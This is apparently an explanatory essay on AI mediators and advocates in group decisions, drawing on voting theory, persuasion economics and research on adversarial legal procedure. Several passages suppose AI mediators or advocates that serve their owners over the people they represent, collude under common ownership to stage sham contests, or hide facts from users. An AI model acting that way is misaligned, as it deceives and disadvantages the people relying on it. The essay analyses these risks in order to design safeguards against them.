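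*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that when no point is unbeatable, an agenda setter can lead voters from any starting point to almost any outcome through a series of majority votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the outcome could even be worse for everyone than some alternative, as d is.

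*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) describes practical limits on this power. The setter has to know everybody's preferences. Voters have to support proposals they like only slightly more than the current one, and vote without considering later votes. The agenda may also need to be very long. Its length can be estimated from the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every line across the map with no more than half the residents on either side. The smaller the yolk, the more clearly the group has a centre. Each vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice its radius. If the radius is $20,000, moving the budget $400,000 from the centre takes at least ten votes, and the proposals may have to jump back and forth across the map.

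AI weakens some of these limits. A human chair rarely knows how each member would rank dozens of budgets, but the Habermas Machine has a model that predicts this kind of ranking. Long agendas are also impractical when people have to vote at every step, but a system using predicted ballots could run hundreds of pairwise votes in seconds.

Two mediators trying to win would stay much closer to the centre. McKelvey (1986) proved that the uncovered set lies within four times the yolk's radius of the yolk's centre, or $80,000 in this example. Miller found in computer simulations that it usually lies within a little over twice the radius. The yolk also tends to shrink as a group grows, at least if its members' views are a random sample from a population with a clear centre.

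Polarised groups have less protection. Miller discusses 2004 calculations by William Bianco, Ivan Jeliazkov and Itai Sened, who used voting data from the US House of Representatives. They found that the uncovered set could be much larger than theorists had expected, and that it was skewed towards the majority party when the parties were far apart. In a town split between two camps, rival mediators may have quite a lot of room to differ, and most of it may favour the larger camp.

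### Why the last proposal matters

The argument for competition so far assumes that the mediators propose at the same time. If the second sees the first's proposal before responding, it can always win, because each of the four options loses to at least one other. When the first proposes the roads, both c and d would beat it, so a second mediator that favours the contractor can choose d and still win. The first can't prevent this, however good it is at winning, because it will lose whatever it proposes and so has no reason to avoid a.

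Longer sequences of proposals can give the last proposer even more power. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) studies groups whose members take turns making proposals. Each proposal that passes becomes the new default, and the group carries out the final default. Members know the order of proposers in advance.

Suppose five neighbourhoods each want a project worth $40,000 to them and nothing to anyone else. Each project would cost every neighbourhood about $10,000. If at least four of the five get a turn to propose, only the last proposer's project survives. If the town would otherwise have built nothing, meeting leaves the last proposer about $30,000 better off and each of the other four about $10,000 worse off.

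It happens because the last proposer needs only two other votes for a majority. Its final package will always include its own project and at most two others, so at least two neighbourhoods can expect to be left out. In earlier rounds, those two benefit from helping the last proposer remove other projects, since they would have to pay for those projects and get nothing back. The three form a majority, and they remove every project except the last proposer's.

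Giving more people a turn to propose can increase the last proposer's power. If there were only one proposal, starting from nothing, its author would have to include two other neighbourhoods' projects to get it passed. With several turns, the last proposer no longer needs to include other neighbourhoods' projects. For the same reason, an organiser who invites more AI mediators into a sequence of proposals could give more power to the one that goes last.

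The danger is confined to groups without a Condorcet winner. Bernheim and colleagues show that if one exists, it wins whatever the order of proposals, provided it is some proposer's favourite or enough people get to propose. They also suggest that keeping the order and finishing time uncertain might weaken the last proposer, but a little advance notice restores most of its power. In large groups choosing among projects like these, the last proposer almost certainly gets the outcome it wants if members learn each proposer's identity one round ahead and learn the finishing time while two rounds are still to follow. A simpler fix is to collect sealed proposals and open them together.

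The advantage of going last also depends on how the group chooses. On X's Community Notes, early writers do better because a note needs time to collect ratings. An organiser has to check which position the group's rule favours before setting the order.

### Rivals that have other aims

Competition removed d from the town's choices because both mediators were trying to win. Strom (1990) distinguishes between political parties that seek votes, parties that seek office and parties that seek particular policies, and a similar distinction applies to AI mediators. Suppose one mediator's owner profits from d and doesn't mind losing the contest. In the table above, this owner cares only about which option the town gets. For the owner, proposing d is now never worse than proposing c, and it is better when the rival proposes a or d, so the same kind of comparison that ruled out d now favors it.

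Rival mediators therefore need to gain more from approval than from any particular outcome. X gives its AI writers this kind of incentive by raising their daily quotas when people rate their notes helpful. A town could pay its mediators only when residents choose their drafts, but that would not deter an owner who would make more from the contractor's $100,000 fee than from the mediation contract.

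The protection against rival mediators relies on their incentive to win. AI advocates are supposed to care about outcomes, so the protection against them relies instead on their loyalty to the people they represent. All three residents prefer c to d, so an advocate that faithfully represents any of them would have no reason to propose d, even if it cared nothing for winning. This protection fails if the advocate serves its maker instead of its resident.

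Neither design helps much if the competitors share a goal. Two mediators that both favour d can both propose it, or they can stage a contest in which one proposes the roads, the other proposes d, and d wins a vote that looks competitive. For sequential proposals, Bernheim and colleagues extended their model to factions whose members all benefit from the same project. If no faction has a majority, the last proposer's faction is not too small, and another member of that faction has proposed earlier, the faction gets its project and nothing else. Several AIs under common ownership could fill these roles without openly coordinating.

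Competitors can also share an interest in keeping others out. McDonald and Samples (2006) describe ballot access laws that made it hard for minor parties to stand in American elections. They cite the legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff's term "bipartisan cartel" for two parties that protect their own incumbents from competition. Similarly, two established mediators might compete over the town's budget and still agree that nobody else should be allowed to draft one. The protection against d depends on someone being free to propose c, so the rules for entry matter as much as the number of competitors.

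### Avoiding the other side's issues

Rivals also choose which issues to talk about, and they may choose different ones. Riker studied this in the 1787 and 1788 campaigns over ratifying the US Constitution, and set out two principles in *The Strategy of Rhetoric* (Riker, 1996). Under the dominance principle, the side winning the argument on an issue keeps talking about it, and the other side drops it. Under the dispersion principle, when neither side is winning on an issue, both drop it and look for one that helps them more.

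In the town, the advocate for the roads might talk about accidents while the library's advocate talks about children's reading. If the library's advocate has no good answer on accidents, replying would only draw attention to them. Residents would then hear two strong cases and very little direct disagreement, which Manin wants organisers to prevent. Dispersion, where both sides avoid a subject because it helps neither, could be worse. Both projects might need expensive maintenance for decades, for example, and neither advocate would mention it. Adding advocates for the same two options would not change this. Requiring each advocate to answer the other's main point would help with accidents, but someone outside the contest, such as a critic, would have to bring up maintenance.

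A side that is losing on every current issue can look for a new one. Rhetoric then becomes heresthetics, because the new issue changes the choice itself. *Comment: Riker's Rhetoric of Ratification*, a response to one of Riker's essays, describes an example he worked out with Evelyn Fink. The Constitution's supporters did not want to make ratification conditional, but they needed votes from people who wanted amendments. The supporters asked for formally unconditional ratification, with an informal promise to amend the document later.

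Adding a second issue can also undo the stability that competition produces on a single issue. Two mediators arguing only about how much to spend on roads should end up at the median. But the one that expects to lose on spending can link it to library hours or to which streets come first, and with two issues, some other proposal can usually beat any proposal on offer. A lone agenda setter also has an incentive to add issues. Ali and colleagues show that it can gain by bundling a one- or two-issue decision with other matters, including some that the group has already settled to its liking, because in their standard model its power becomes almost unlimited with three or more issues.

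Legislatures often deal with this by restricting what a proposal may change. If the town voted on each issue separately, the median position on each issue would be a stable winner, although a package that changed several issues at once might beat the combined result. A rule that limited proposals to the original question would stop a losing mediator from changing the subject, but it would also exclude any issue the question had left out.

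## When does competition between persuaders leave the listener better informed?

The voting results hold people's preferences fixed, but a mediator can also change what people believe about the options. It can choose which facts to supply, or how to explain facts that everyone already has. Economists have modelled both, and competition is a much better check on the choice of facts than on the explanation.

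### Competing to supply facts

Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who wants convictions can't lie, but can choose what kind of investigation to run. The prosecutor could pick a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the people flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, twice as many as a fully accurate test would lead to. A defence lawyer working alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone.

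*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that the judge learns the whole truth when both lawyers take part. The defence can run a further test on the 60 flagged defendants and clear the 30 innocent ones, and the prosecutor can't undo this. Each persuader can add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it. So in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, no fact stays hidden if any persuader would gain from revealing it. Adding persuaders, setting their interests further apart or stopping them from colluding never makes the possible outcomes, taken together, less informative.

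The result depends on strong assumptions: investigation takes no money or effort, every persuader can investigate anything, and none starts with private information. It also assumes that the listener absorbs everything without effort, so no persuader can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. In practice, an AI could easily bury evidence this way. For cases where investigation does take money or effort, Dewatripont and Tirole made a separate argument for competition in 1999, showing that hiring advocates with opposed interests can work better than hiring one unbiased investigator.

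Competition also reveals less where the persuaders' interests coincide. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two firms whose products may both be good, both be bad, or differ, with only the second firm's being good. The firms disagree about whether customers should know that only the second product is good, so customers find out whether it is. But both firms want customers to think that both products are good, so customers may never learn whether both are bad. Similarly, advocates for the roads and the library might reveal which project is better value while hiding that both are poor value.

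Adding persuaders can even leave the listener worse off. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two persuaders both reveal a minor fact and hide an important one, although they and the listener would all prefer the reverse. Neither persuader can fix this alone, because the other would still reveal the minor fact, and both persuaders are worse off if the listener knows both facts.

In a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested the basic idea on 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. A sender, who earned money only if the guess was red, chose a perfect detector, a detector that reported a fifth of blue balls as red, or no detector. In some sessions a second sender, who earned money only if the guess was blue, saw the first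 sender's detector and its report, then chose a detector that misreported some red balls as blue.

In this experiment, receivers guessed correctly 86 percent of the time with one sender and 93 percent with two. Perfect use of the signals would have raised those figures to 87.9 and 95.6 percent. Competition clearly helped, but theory predicted that it would reveal everything. The second sender helped mainly by supplying missing evidence. Its extra signal accounted for about 73 percent of the gain in information, and more informative signals from the first sender accounted for only 27 percent. First senders still chose the flawed detector most often. It earned them about as much as the perfect one because second senders and receivers didn't always respond in the way that would have punished it.

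### When the biases of AI advisers cancel out

An AI adviser may share many of its user's aims and still favour its owner's interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition protects a user whose advisers all have different biases. In their model, each company first fixes how its AI will converse, as it does when it trains and releases a model. The user then talks to the AIs and chooses an action.

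Let u(a, y) be how good action *a* is for the user when the true state of the world is *y*, and let U_i(a, y) be how good it is for AI number *i*. The condition is that there are weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

|w_1 U_1(a, y) + … + w_k U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The condition is that some weighted sum of the AIs' goals comes within ε of the user's goals, apart from a constant. No single AI's goals have to be close to the user's. If the condition holds, and a perfectly aligned AI could have taught the user which action was best, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that AI.

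Suppose one resident is deciding for the town and can repair the roads, extend the library or keep the money. One project is worth 60 points to the resident and the other is worth 40, but the resident has no idea which is better. Keeping the money is also worth 40. Two AI advisers know which project is better. Both share the resident's aims, but a paving company owns one and a library builder owns the other. Each adviser gains 15 points if its owner gets the contract and loses 15 if the rival does. If the roads are the better project, the payoffs are as follows.

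| Decision | Resident | Paving company's adviser | Library builder's adviser | Average of the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the roads | 60 | 75 | 45 | 60 |
| Extend the library | 40 | 25 | 55 | 40 |
| Keep the money | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The average of the two advisers matches the resident exactly, including when the library is better. The condition therefore holds with a weight of one half on each adviser and with both *c* and ε equal to zero.

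A resident who learns the truth gets 60 points. Each adviser also averages 60, because it gets 75 when its owner's project is better and 45 when it isn't. If both advisers keep quiet and the resident picks the roads, the resident averages 50, the paving company's adviser 65 and the library builder's adviser 35. The library builder's adviser can raise its own average to 60 by revealing the truth, so it won't stay quiet. The same reasoning rules out any arrangement that leaves the resident below 60. The advisers' payoffs always add up to twice the resident's, so at least one adviser must be getting less than 60 and would gain by revealing the truth.

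Collina and colleagues give a similar example in which rival drug companies sponsor medical AIs. Each AI favours its sponsor's drugs, but each drug has only one maker, so the biases cancel if all the relevant companies take part.

The resident may also have a concern that neither adviser shares. There is a 40 percent chance that both projects will need expensive upkeep, which would make either one worth 40 points less to the resident. The advisers know whether this will happen, but it doesn't affect their payoffs. A fully informed resident would build the better project if upkeep was cheap and keep the money if it was expensive, for an average of 52 points.

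Neither adviser has a reason to reveal that upkeep is expensive, because the resident would then keep the money and each adviser would get 40 points. Each gets at least 45 if the better project goes ahead. So in one equilibrium, the resident learns which project is better, hears nothing about upkeep, builds that project and averages 44 points.

The guarantee is now too weak to protect the resident. The better project is worth 60 points to the resident if upkeep is cheap and 20 if it is expensive, but the advisers' payoffs are the same in both cases, so any weighted sum of them is off by at least 20 points in one case or the other. With ε at 20, the guarantee allows a loss of 40 points from the best possible average of 52. That leaves a guaranteed 12, when the resident could get 40 by keeping the money without asking anyone. Adding an adviser that shared the resident's concern about upkeep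 would help, but adding more advisers whose payoffs ignored upkeep would not, however fiercely they competed.

Consulting several AIs is also different from making them compete. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. But suppose each lawyer is unaware of the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence chooses evidence that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge averages 5/3 instead of 2, despite hearing from both sides. A town that consulted three chatbots would be in much the same position if their makers had never considered one another.

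If the user tries all the AIs and then relies on the best one, the same limit of 2ε applies even if no AI could teach the user the best action. This is like a town testing several mediators before hiring one. In small simulations of this arrangement, adding a second AI usually made the user significantly better off.

Collina and colleagues tested whether real AIs are diverse enough to meet the condition, using US opinion polls that people and nine LLMs had answered. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, they found the weighted combination of the models' answers that best matched each person's answers to some of the questions, then tested it on the rest. The best combination consistently matched people better than the best single model did, and the error generally shrank as they added models.

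In two other tests, they created 100 AI personas by rewording a prompt, then combined the personas' answers to match a target. One target was the moral judgements that the same LLM gave under the original prompt, and the other was people's average film ratings. Compared with the best single persona, the best weighted combination reduced the error by about half for the moral judgements and by about three quarters for the films. A simple average did worse than the best single persona on films, so the weights matter.

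These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, whereas the guarantee depends on the largest error for any action in any state. A combination of models could match a person's opinions on nearly every question and still miss a concern that no model shares. The tests also measured how closely opinions matched, without making the models compete.

### Why one text for everyone is harder to protect

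When several users want different things, the result depends on whether an AI can treat them separately. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each AI company's payoff is roughly a sum of parts, one for each user's action. Its weak condition is that each user's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the companies' parts for that user, again with no negative weights.

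If companies can set a separate policy for each user, as they can with chatbots that remember people, this weak condition is enough to protect everyone. In every equilibrium, each user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI that had only the information all the companies share. If one user were doing badly, some company would gain by offering that user something better without changing its policies for the others.

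If each AI uses one public policy for all users, competition between them may reveal nothing useful. Suppose a town has 100 contractors, and only one is honest. Two residents, Ana and Ben, each want to hire a contractor. Hiring the honest contractor is worth 100 points to a resident, hiring nobody is worth 5, and hiring a dishonest one is worth nothing. A random choice would average 1 point, so an uninformed resident hires nobody. Two AIs know who is honest. The first gains 25 points if Ana hires the honest contractor and 75 if Ben hires nobody. The second gains 25 if Ben hires the honest contractor and 75 if Ana hires nobody.

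With separate policies, the first AI tells Ana and the second tells Ben, so both residents get 100 points. With a public policy, whatever the first AI tells Ana also reaches Ben, so telling her would lose the AI 75 points and gain it 25. The second AI faces the same trade-off. If both AIs stay silent, neither can gain by speaking, and each resident gets 5 points. Competition doesn't rule out this equilibrium, although others are possible. Collina and colleagues prove their result with a case of this form.

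A stronger condition makes public policies safe. Each company's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, with no negative weights, so that no company gains from anybody's ignorance. The companies must also be able to reveal everything they know, or have enough rounds of conversation to find out what each user needs. Even then, adding one user with different interests can remove the existing users' protection, which can't happen with separate policies. Using the same kind of polling data, with demographic groups as the users, Collina and colleagues found that LLMs came close to meeting the weak condition, although some groups were harder to match than others. Errors for the stronger condition were roughly 40 percent larger.

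Neither paper models a mediator that drafts a text for a group, but one statement issued to a whole group seems to resemble the public case. A rival mediator might have reason to tell the library's supporters about a hidden cost of the roads but keep quiet because the roads' supporters would read it too. AI advocates that talk privately with their own factions are closer to the case with separate policies, at least until the group has to agree on a single text.

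### Competing to explain the same facts

In all these models, listeners know what a fact means once they have it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who offer only explanations of a record everyone can see, and no new facts. This is close to framing, since an explanation can make some parts of the record count more than others. The listener adopts whichever explanation makes the record most probable, given what the listener already believed.

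Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two ventures failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict the sixth. Before seeing the record, the investor thinks every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, which gives a forecast of 50 percent. The true success rate is the same for all five ventures, so the correct forecast is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of ventures plus two, which is 4/7, or 57 percent.

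A persuader who wants the investor to invest says that the entrepreneur has changed and only the last three ventures count. By the same formula, the forecast rises to 4/5, or 80 percent. This false explanation also fits the record better than the truth does. If one success rate governs all five ventures, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7 percent. If the rate changed after the second venture, the probability is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, which is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The investor prefers the false explanation because it fits better, which the persuader can arrange by looking at the results before deciding where to place the change.

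A rival who wants the investor to stay away says that this record was bound to happen, whatever the entrepreneur's ability. Under that explanation the record has a probability of 100 percent, so no other explanation can fit it better. But if good and bad entrepreneurs would have produced the same record, it contains no information about this entrepreneur's ability, and the investor returns to the earlier estimate of 50 percent.

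Schwartzstein and Sunderam's analysis of competition confirms this last step, provided the investor will consider any explanation at all. If one persuader wants a higher forecast and another a lower one, the only equilibrium is the investor's original belief. An explanation that pushes the forecast above 50 percent cannot fit the record perfectly, so the pessimist can beat it by saying the record was inevitable, which does fit perfectly. The optimist can do the same to any explanation that pushes the forecast below 50 percent.

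The 80 percent figure comes from a less open-minded investor, who accepts only explanations of the form "only the last K ventures matter". Of these, "the last three" fits the record best and also gives the highest forecast. The pessimist has no better explanation, so the forecast stays at 80 percent despite the competition. In another example with a limited set of explanations, Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that the listener still learned part of what the data would have taught, even with competition. An investor who will believe anything is at greater risk from a lone persuader, who could raise the forecast to 99 percent by claiming that only the best one in 60 entrepreneurs ever produces such a record. That claim fits the record exactly as well as the truth does, and in the model the persuader wins ties.

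These results reflect a trade-off between an explanation's fit, meaning the probability it assigns to the record, and how far it moves beliefs. The best possible fit for an explanation that leads the listener to a given set of beliefs is 1 divided by the largest factor by which the probability of any state of the world rises. If the probability of some state doubles, for instance, the explanation can give the record a probability of at most 50 percent. Competition to fit the record therefore favours explanations that change people's beliefs very little.

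The rival helps somewhat in this case, because 50 percent is closer to the correct forecast of 57 than either 80 or 99 is. But the forecast would return to 50 percent whatever the entrepreneur's record. After 100 successes in a row, the correct forecast would be about 99 percent, yet two opposed persuaders could still leave a sufficiently credulous investor at 50. Few real investors would believe that 100 successes are no evidence of ability, so the danger is greatest where the evidence is messy enough to support many explanations. A town's accident figures might well be like this, since advocates can argue about the weather, the traffic and which years to count.

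A mediator that gives only the true explanation is at a disadvantage in such a contest, because the true explanation often attributes some of what happened to chance and so fits the past poorly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a false explanation leading to the correct beliefs about the entrepreneur could fit the record 29 times better than the true one. Against a rival willing to use that false explanation, the optimist could raise the forecast only to 76 percent, compared with 99 percent against a rival who gave the true one. Adding more persuaders can also eliminate an equilibrium in which the listener would have held the correct belief.

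Separate messages helped users obtain facts, but they can also make it easier to manipulate how people interpret facts. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants two people to invest in a fund that has done well. Pat initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the fund is good, Oscar thinks 40 percent, and each will invest only if their estimate rises above 50 percent. The broker can persuade both by giving each a different explanation, but no single explanation works on both. The explanation most favourable to the fund that Oscar would accept raises Pat's estimate to only 38 percent. Having to make one public statement to the whole town would restrict a lone mediator in the same way, although it also weakens the incentive to reveal facts.

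These results are theoretical, and they assume listeners who can't think of explanations themselves and who ignore that persuaders chose theirs after seeing the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that the main results survive, at least qualitatively, when listeners are more suspicious of biased persuaders or average the explanations they hear. If the results are right, rivals can expose hidden facts and still keep people from learning from known ones. A town could reduce the second problem by requiring its mediators to state how they would interpret a traffic survey before anyone sees the results, so that none could fit an explanation to the numbers afterwards.

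## What does adversarial legal procedure show?

Courts have relied on competing persuaders for centuries. In the adversarial procedure traditional in England and the United States, each side gathers evidence and presents its case to a judge or jury that mostly listens. In the inquisitorial procedure traditional in continental Europe, the judge investigates. AI advocates resemble the lawyers in an adversarial court. A single AI mediator that reads everyone's comments and asks its own questions is closer to an inquisitorial judge, except that the group makes the final decision.

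In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the legal scholar Damaska compares how continental and adversarial courts handle witnesses. A continental judge reads a file on the case, asks each witness to tell the story, and then does most of the questioning. The parties can add questions at the end, but coaching a witness beforehand comes close to a crime. In an adversarial court, each party calls its own witnesses, often after going over their testimony in a lawyer's office, and the other side cross-examines them.

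Both systems have weaknesses. A judge who has read the file starts with a theory of what happened and may be more receptive to evidence that fits it. Leaving the evidence to the parties lets a judge suspend judgement for longer, but the judge then hears only what they choose to present.

### Who frames the dispute

In American courts, the parties decide which issues the court will rule on, a rule known as the party presentation principle. *A “Radical Transformation”* (Turley, 2020) quotes the Supreme Court's statement of this principle in an earlier case: "we rely on the parties to frame the issues for decision".

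The Court enforced the principle in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Willamette Law Online's *U.S. v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) explains that Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, who owned an immigration consulting firm, filed paperwork for clients seeking legal status long after the deadline had passed. She was convicted under a law against encouraging illegal immigration, and she appealed. The appeals court invited three outside organisations to submit arguments and join a further hearing. It then reversed her conviction, finding the law unconstitutionally broad.

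Sineneng-Smith had never raised that question, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith*, and the Supreme Court unanimously vacated the ruling. The appeals court had to reconsider the case "shaped by the parties" rather than the one "designed by the appeals panel", as quoted in Carlton Fields' *Welcome to the Party, Pal*.

The appeals court brought more participants into the case, but it chose both the new participants and the new question. A town's mediator could likewise invite three more AIs to debate a question that no resident had asked.

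Courts that keep to the issues the parties raise can also miss one that both sides overlook or prefer to avoid. The new question had helped Sineneng-Smith, but her own side had not raised it. Similarly, a debate between roads and a library could leave out the upkeep costs of both. Damaska notes that a continental court must investigate every relevant fact within the charge, including those the parties would rather leave out.

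### The same facts in one voice or two

In 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind tested whether adversarial presentation protects judges from their own expectations. College students decided whether a man who used force in a tavern fight had acted lawfully in self-defence. The researchers first gave half the students a series of similar cases in which the force was mostly unlawful, so that they would expect guilt. All the students then heard the same 50 short statements of fact, 25 for each side. Some heard one person read all 50, while others heard a prosecutor read one half and a defence lawyer read the other.

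The number of speakers made no significant difference to students with no prior expectation. Students who expected guilt were significantly more likely to find the man guilty when one person read everything. In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's research, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them but listen less critically to a presenter who seems balanced.

Damaska doubted that the experiment revealed much about finding the truth. The case had no correct answer, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. The evidence was also perfectly balanced, so a slight influence could easily affect the result. Above all, the experiment's "inquisitorial" judges only listened, whereas judges in a real inquisitorial system ask the questions. He concluded that the experiment had compared two ways of summing up established facts.

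That makes the experiment a poor test of continental courts but quite a good one of AI mediators, which also tend to present both sides' points in a single neutral voice. The experiment suggests that a group with a strong preconception might resist that preconception better if two advocates presented the same points. The speaking order would need care, because the side that spoke last had more influence on the students.

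### Advocates with weak cases search harder

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) studied the lawyers instead of the judge. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students investigated a similar fight by buying facts with points. The students believed that leftover points would raise their pay, and each extra fact cost more than the last. Half represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

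The partisans bought more facts than the students helping the judge only when the evidence was against them. When 25 percent of the facts favoured their side, the partisans bought an average of 26, compared with about 20 for the other group. When 50 or 75 percent did, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients. When the researchers paired opposing partisans, evidence that was split 25 to 75 reached the judge as about 36 to 64. The shift is roughly what we would expect from the extra effort of students with the weak case. Against another partisan, they bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 helped them, while students with the strong case bought 17, of which about 13 helped them. If each side passed on only the facts that helped it, the judge would receive about 20 facts, and 7 of them, or 35 percent, would favor the weak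 case.

This correction is useful if the early evidence was lopsided by chance. But if the evidence favours one side by three to one, the judge will think the case is closer than it is. When both students in a pair were helping the judge, they passed on almost exactly the balance of evidence they had found, whether or not it was representative. Competition also didn't increase the number of different facts presented to the judge, which was about the same in every arrangement.

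Pairing a partisan with someone who was helping the judge distorted the evidence most. Evidence split 50 to 50 reached the judge as 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour, and evidence already 75 to 25 in the partisan's favour became 88 to 12. The town could have this problem if the library's supporters had an AI advocate and the thirty people who want a rebate had to rely on a neutral mediator.

Diamond and Zeisel point out that each student had only one case. A lawyer with many clients might give up on a weak case, or settle it, and put the effort into one that looks easier to win. AI advocates can work on many cases at once, so they may have less reason to do this. However, whoever pays for them could still cut the budget of a side that seems likely to lose.

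### Partisans can change what witnesses remember

A lawyer's questions can change the evidence. *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980) reports two studies in which undergraduate witnesses, 52 in one study and 51 in the other, watched a film of a fight. Another student, playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, interviewed each witness, and the witnesses testified a week after watching the film.

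In both studies, witnesses whom a partisan had interviewed slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant affected how people who heard the testimony assigned responsibility for the fight. But partisans who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to have a stronger effect than their students, but acknowledged that real courts may have safeguards that the simulation lacked.

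Damaska's explanation is that witnesses tend to fill gaps in their memory with whatever the interviewer seems to expect, and may later be unable to tell these additions from what they saw. An AI advocate that interviews its own faction could have a similar effect on opinions. If the roads' advocate keeps asking residents about accidents, some who only wanted a quicker drive may come to believe that safety was their reason all along.

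*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing a partisan role also skews how lawyers interpret evidence and judge their own cases. Their clients may then get overconfident advice about whether to compromise.

### Which procedure uncovers a hidden fact?

In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues reported an experiment in which two parties competed for a sum of money and only one of them knew a decisive fact. A referee earned the most by awarding all of the money to the correct party. Only the referee could ask questions in the inquisitorial version, and only the parties could in the adversarial version.

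The referee's questioning uncovered the hidden fact more often when the uninformed party started with no hint of it. If that party had even a slight clue, questioning by the parties did better, because an opponent has a strong motive to follow up a clue.

If only one mediator knows that its owner also owns the contractor that keeps a tenth of the town's rebate, a rival may never think to ask about it. A neutral official who asks every mediator about its owner's interests would be more likely to find out.

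*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that when the fact stayed hidden, adversarial referees were more likely than inquisitorial ones to split the money equally. An equal split always gave half the money to the wrong party. A group that can't tell which of two advocates is right might also settle for the midpoint, even when one of them has no case.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares adversarial and inquisitorial procedure mathematically. In its model, an adversarial court sees the evidence most favourable to each side and works from the difference between the two extremes, while an inquisitorial court averages a sample of the evidence. The parties have better information, but the inquisitorial judge is neutral, and neither procedure is better in all circumstances.

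### Paying two partisans or one investigator

Someone who commissions an investigation often can't tell how hard the investigator tried. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole argue that, in that case, opposed advocates can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator.

Suppose the town will save its $1 million unless somebody finds a strong argument for the roads or the library. Looking into either project takes $1,000 worth of effort and has a 30 percent chance of producing such an argument. If there are strong arguments for both, they cancel out and the town saves the money. The town can't observe effort, so it can only base payment on its final decision.

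A neutral investigator gets a fee if the town chooses either project. Looking into one project gives a 30 percent chance of earning the fee. Looking into both raises this only to 42 percent, because finding two strong arguments earns nothing. The fee has to be about $8,333 to make the extra 12 percentage points worth another $1,000 of effort. The town then pays $3,500 on average for $2,000 worth of work.

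Now suppose the town hires an advocate for each project and pays only the one whose project it chooses. An advocate who does the work has a 21 percent chance of being paid, which is the 30 percent chance of finding a strong argument times the 70 percent chance that the other advocate doesn't. A fee of about $4,762 is enough to make the work worthwhile, and the town pays $2,000 on average. If each search had at least a 50 percent chance of success, no fee of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to look into both projects.

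The argument is weaker for AI if the town can inspect a record of each search, because it could then reward the work directly. Searching also takes an AI much less effort than it takes a person. But a developer might train a mediator mainly on whether groups accept its proposals. That training would similarly discourage the mediator from looking for arguments that cancel out its own.

### The case for letting the judge investigate

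In 1985, the legal historian John Langbein argued that American civil courts should learn from German ones, where judges take the lead in gathering facts. German lawyers are still partisan. They suggest witnesses, point out gaps in the evidence and argue about the law. But they have little role in preparing witnesses, and the court normally selects the experts, so the parties can't pick ones who favor their side. The judge can also begin with the issue most likely to settle the case, which may make further investigation unnecessary.

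Langbein thought that partisan preparation and questioning made testimony less reliable. Sheppard and Vidmar's results support him on preparation, but their study did not test cross-examination. Langbein also pointed to checks that help keep German judges fair. Judges have to give written reasons, appeal courts can reconsider the facts, and a judge's career depends partly on the quality of his or her work.

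A town could borrow this arrangement by letting one mediator gather the comments and draft the ballot while an advocate for each faction demands further inquiries. The advocates would still compete, but none would control the evidence. The mediator would have to explain in writing why it left out an option such as the rebate, and a second mediator could redo the work on appeal.

The two systems also differ less than their labels suggest. Diamond and Zeisel note that prosecution and defence oppose each other in European courts too, and that lawyers in both systems suggest most of the evidence. The main difference is who asks most of the questions. Diamond and Zeisel suspect that the best procedure may lie between the two.

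### Why adversarial procedure feels fairer

Thibaut and Walker also studied which procedure people consider fair. In one experiment, students took part in a mock trial for business espionage, and both participants and observers preferred the adversarial version. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it, although French and German courts use an inquisitorial system.

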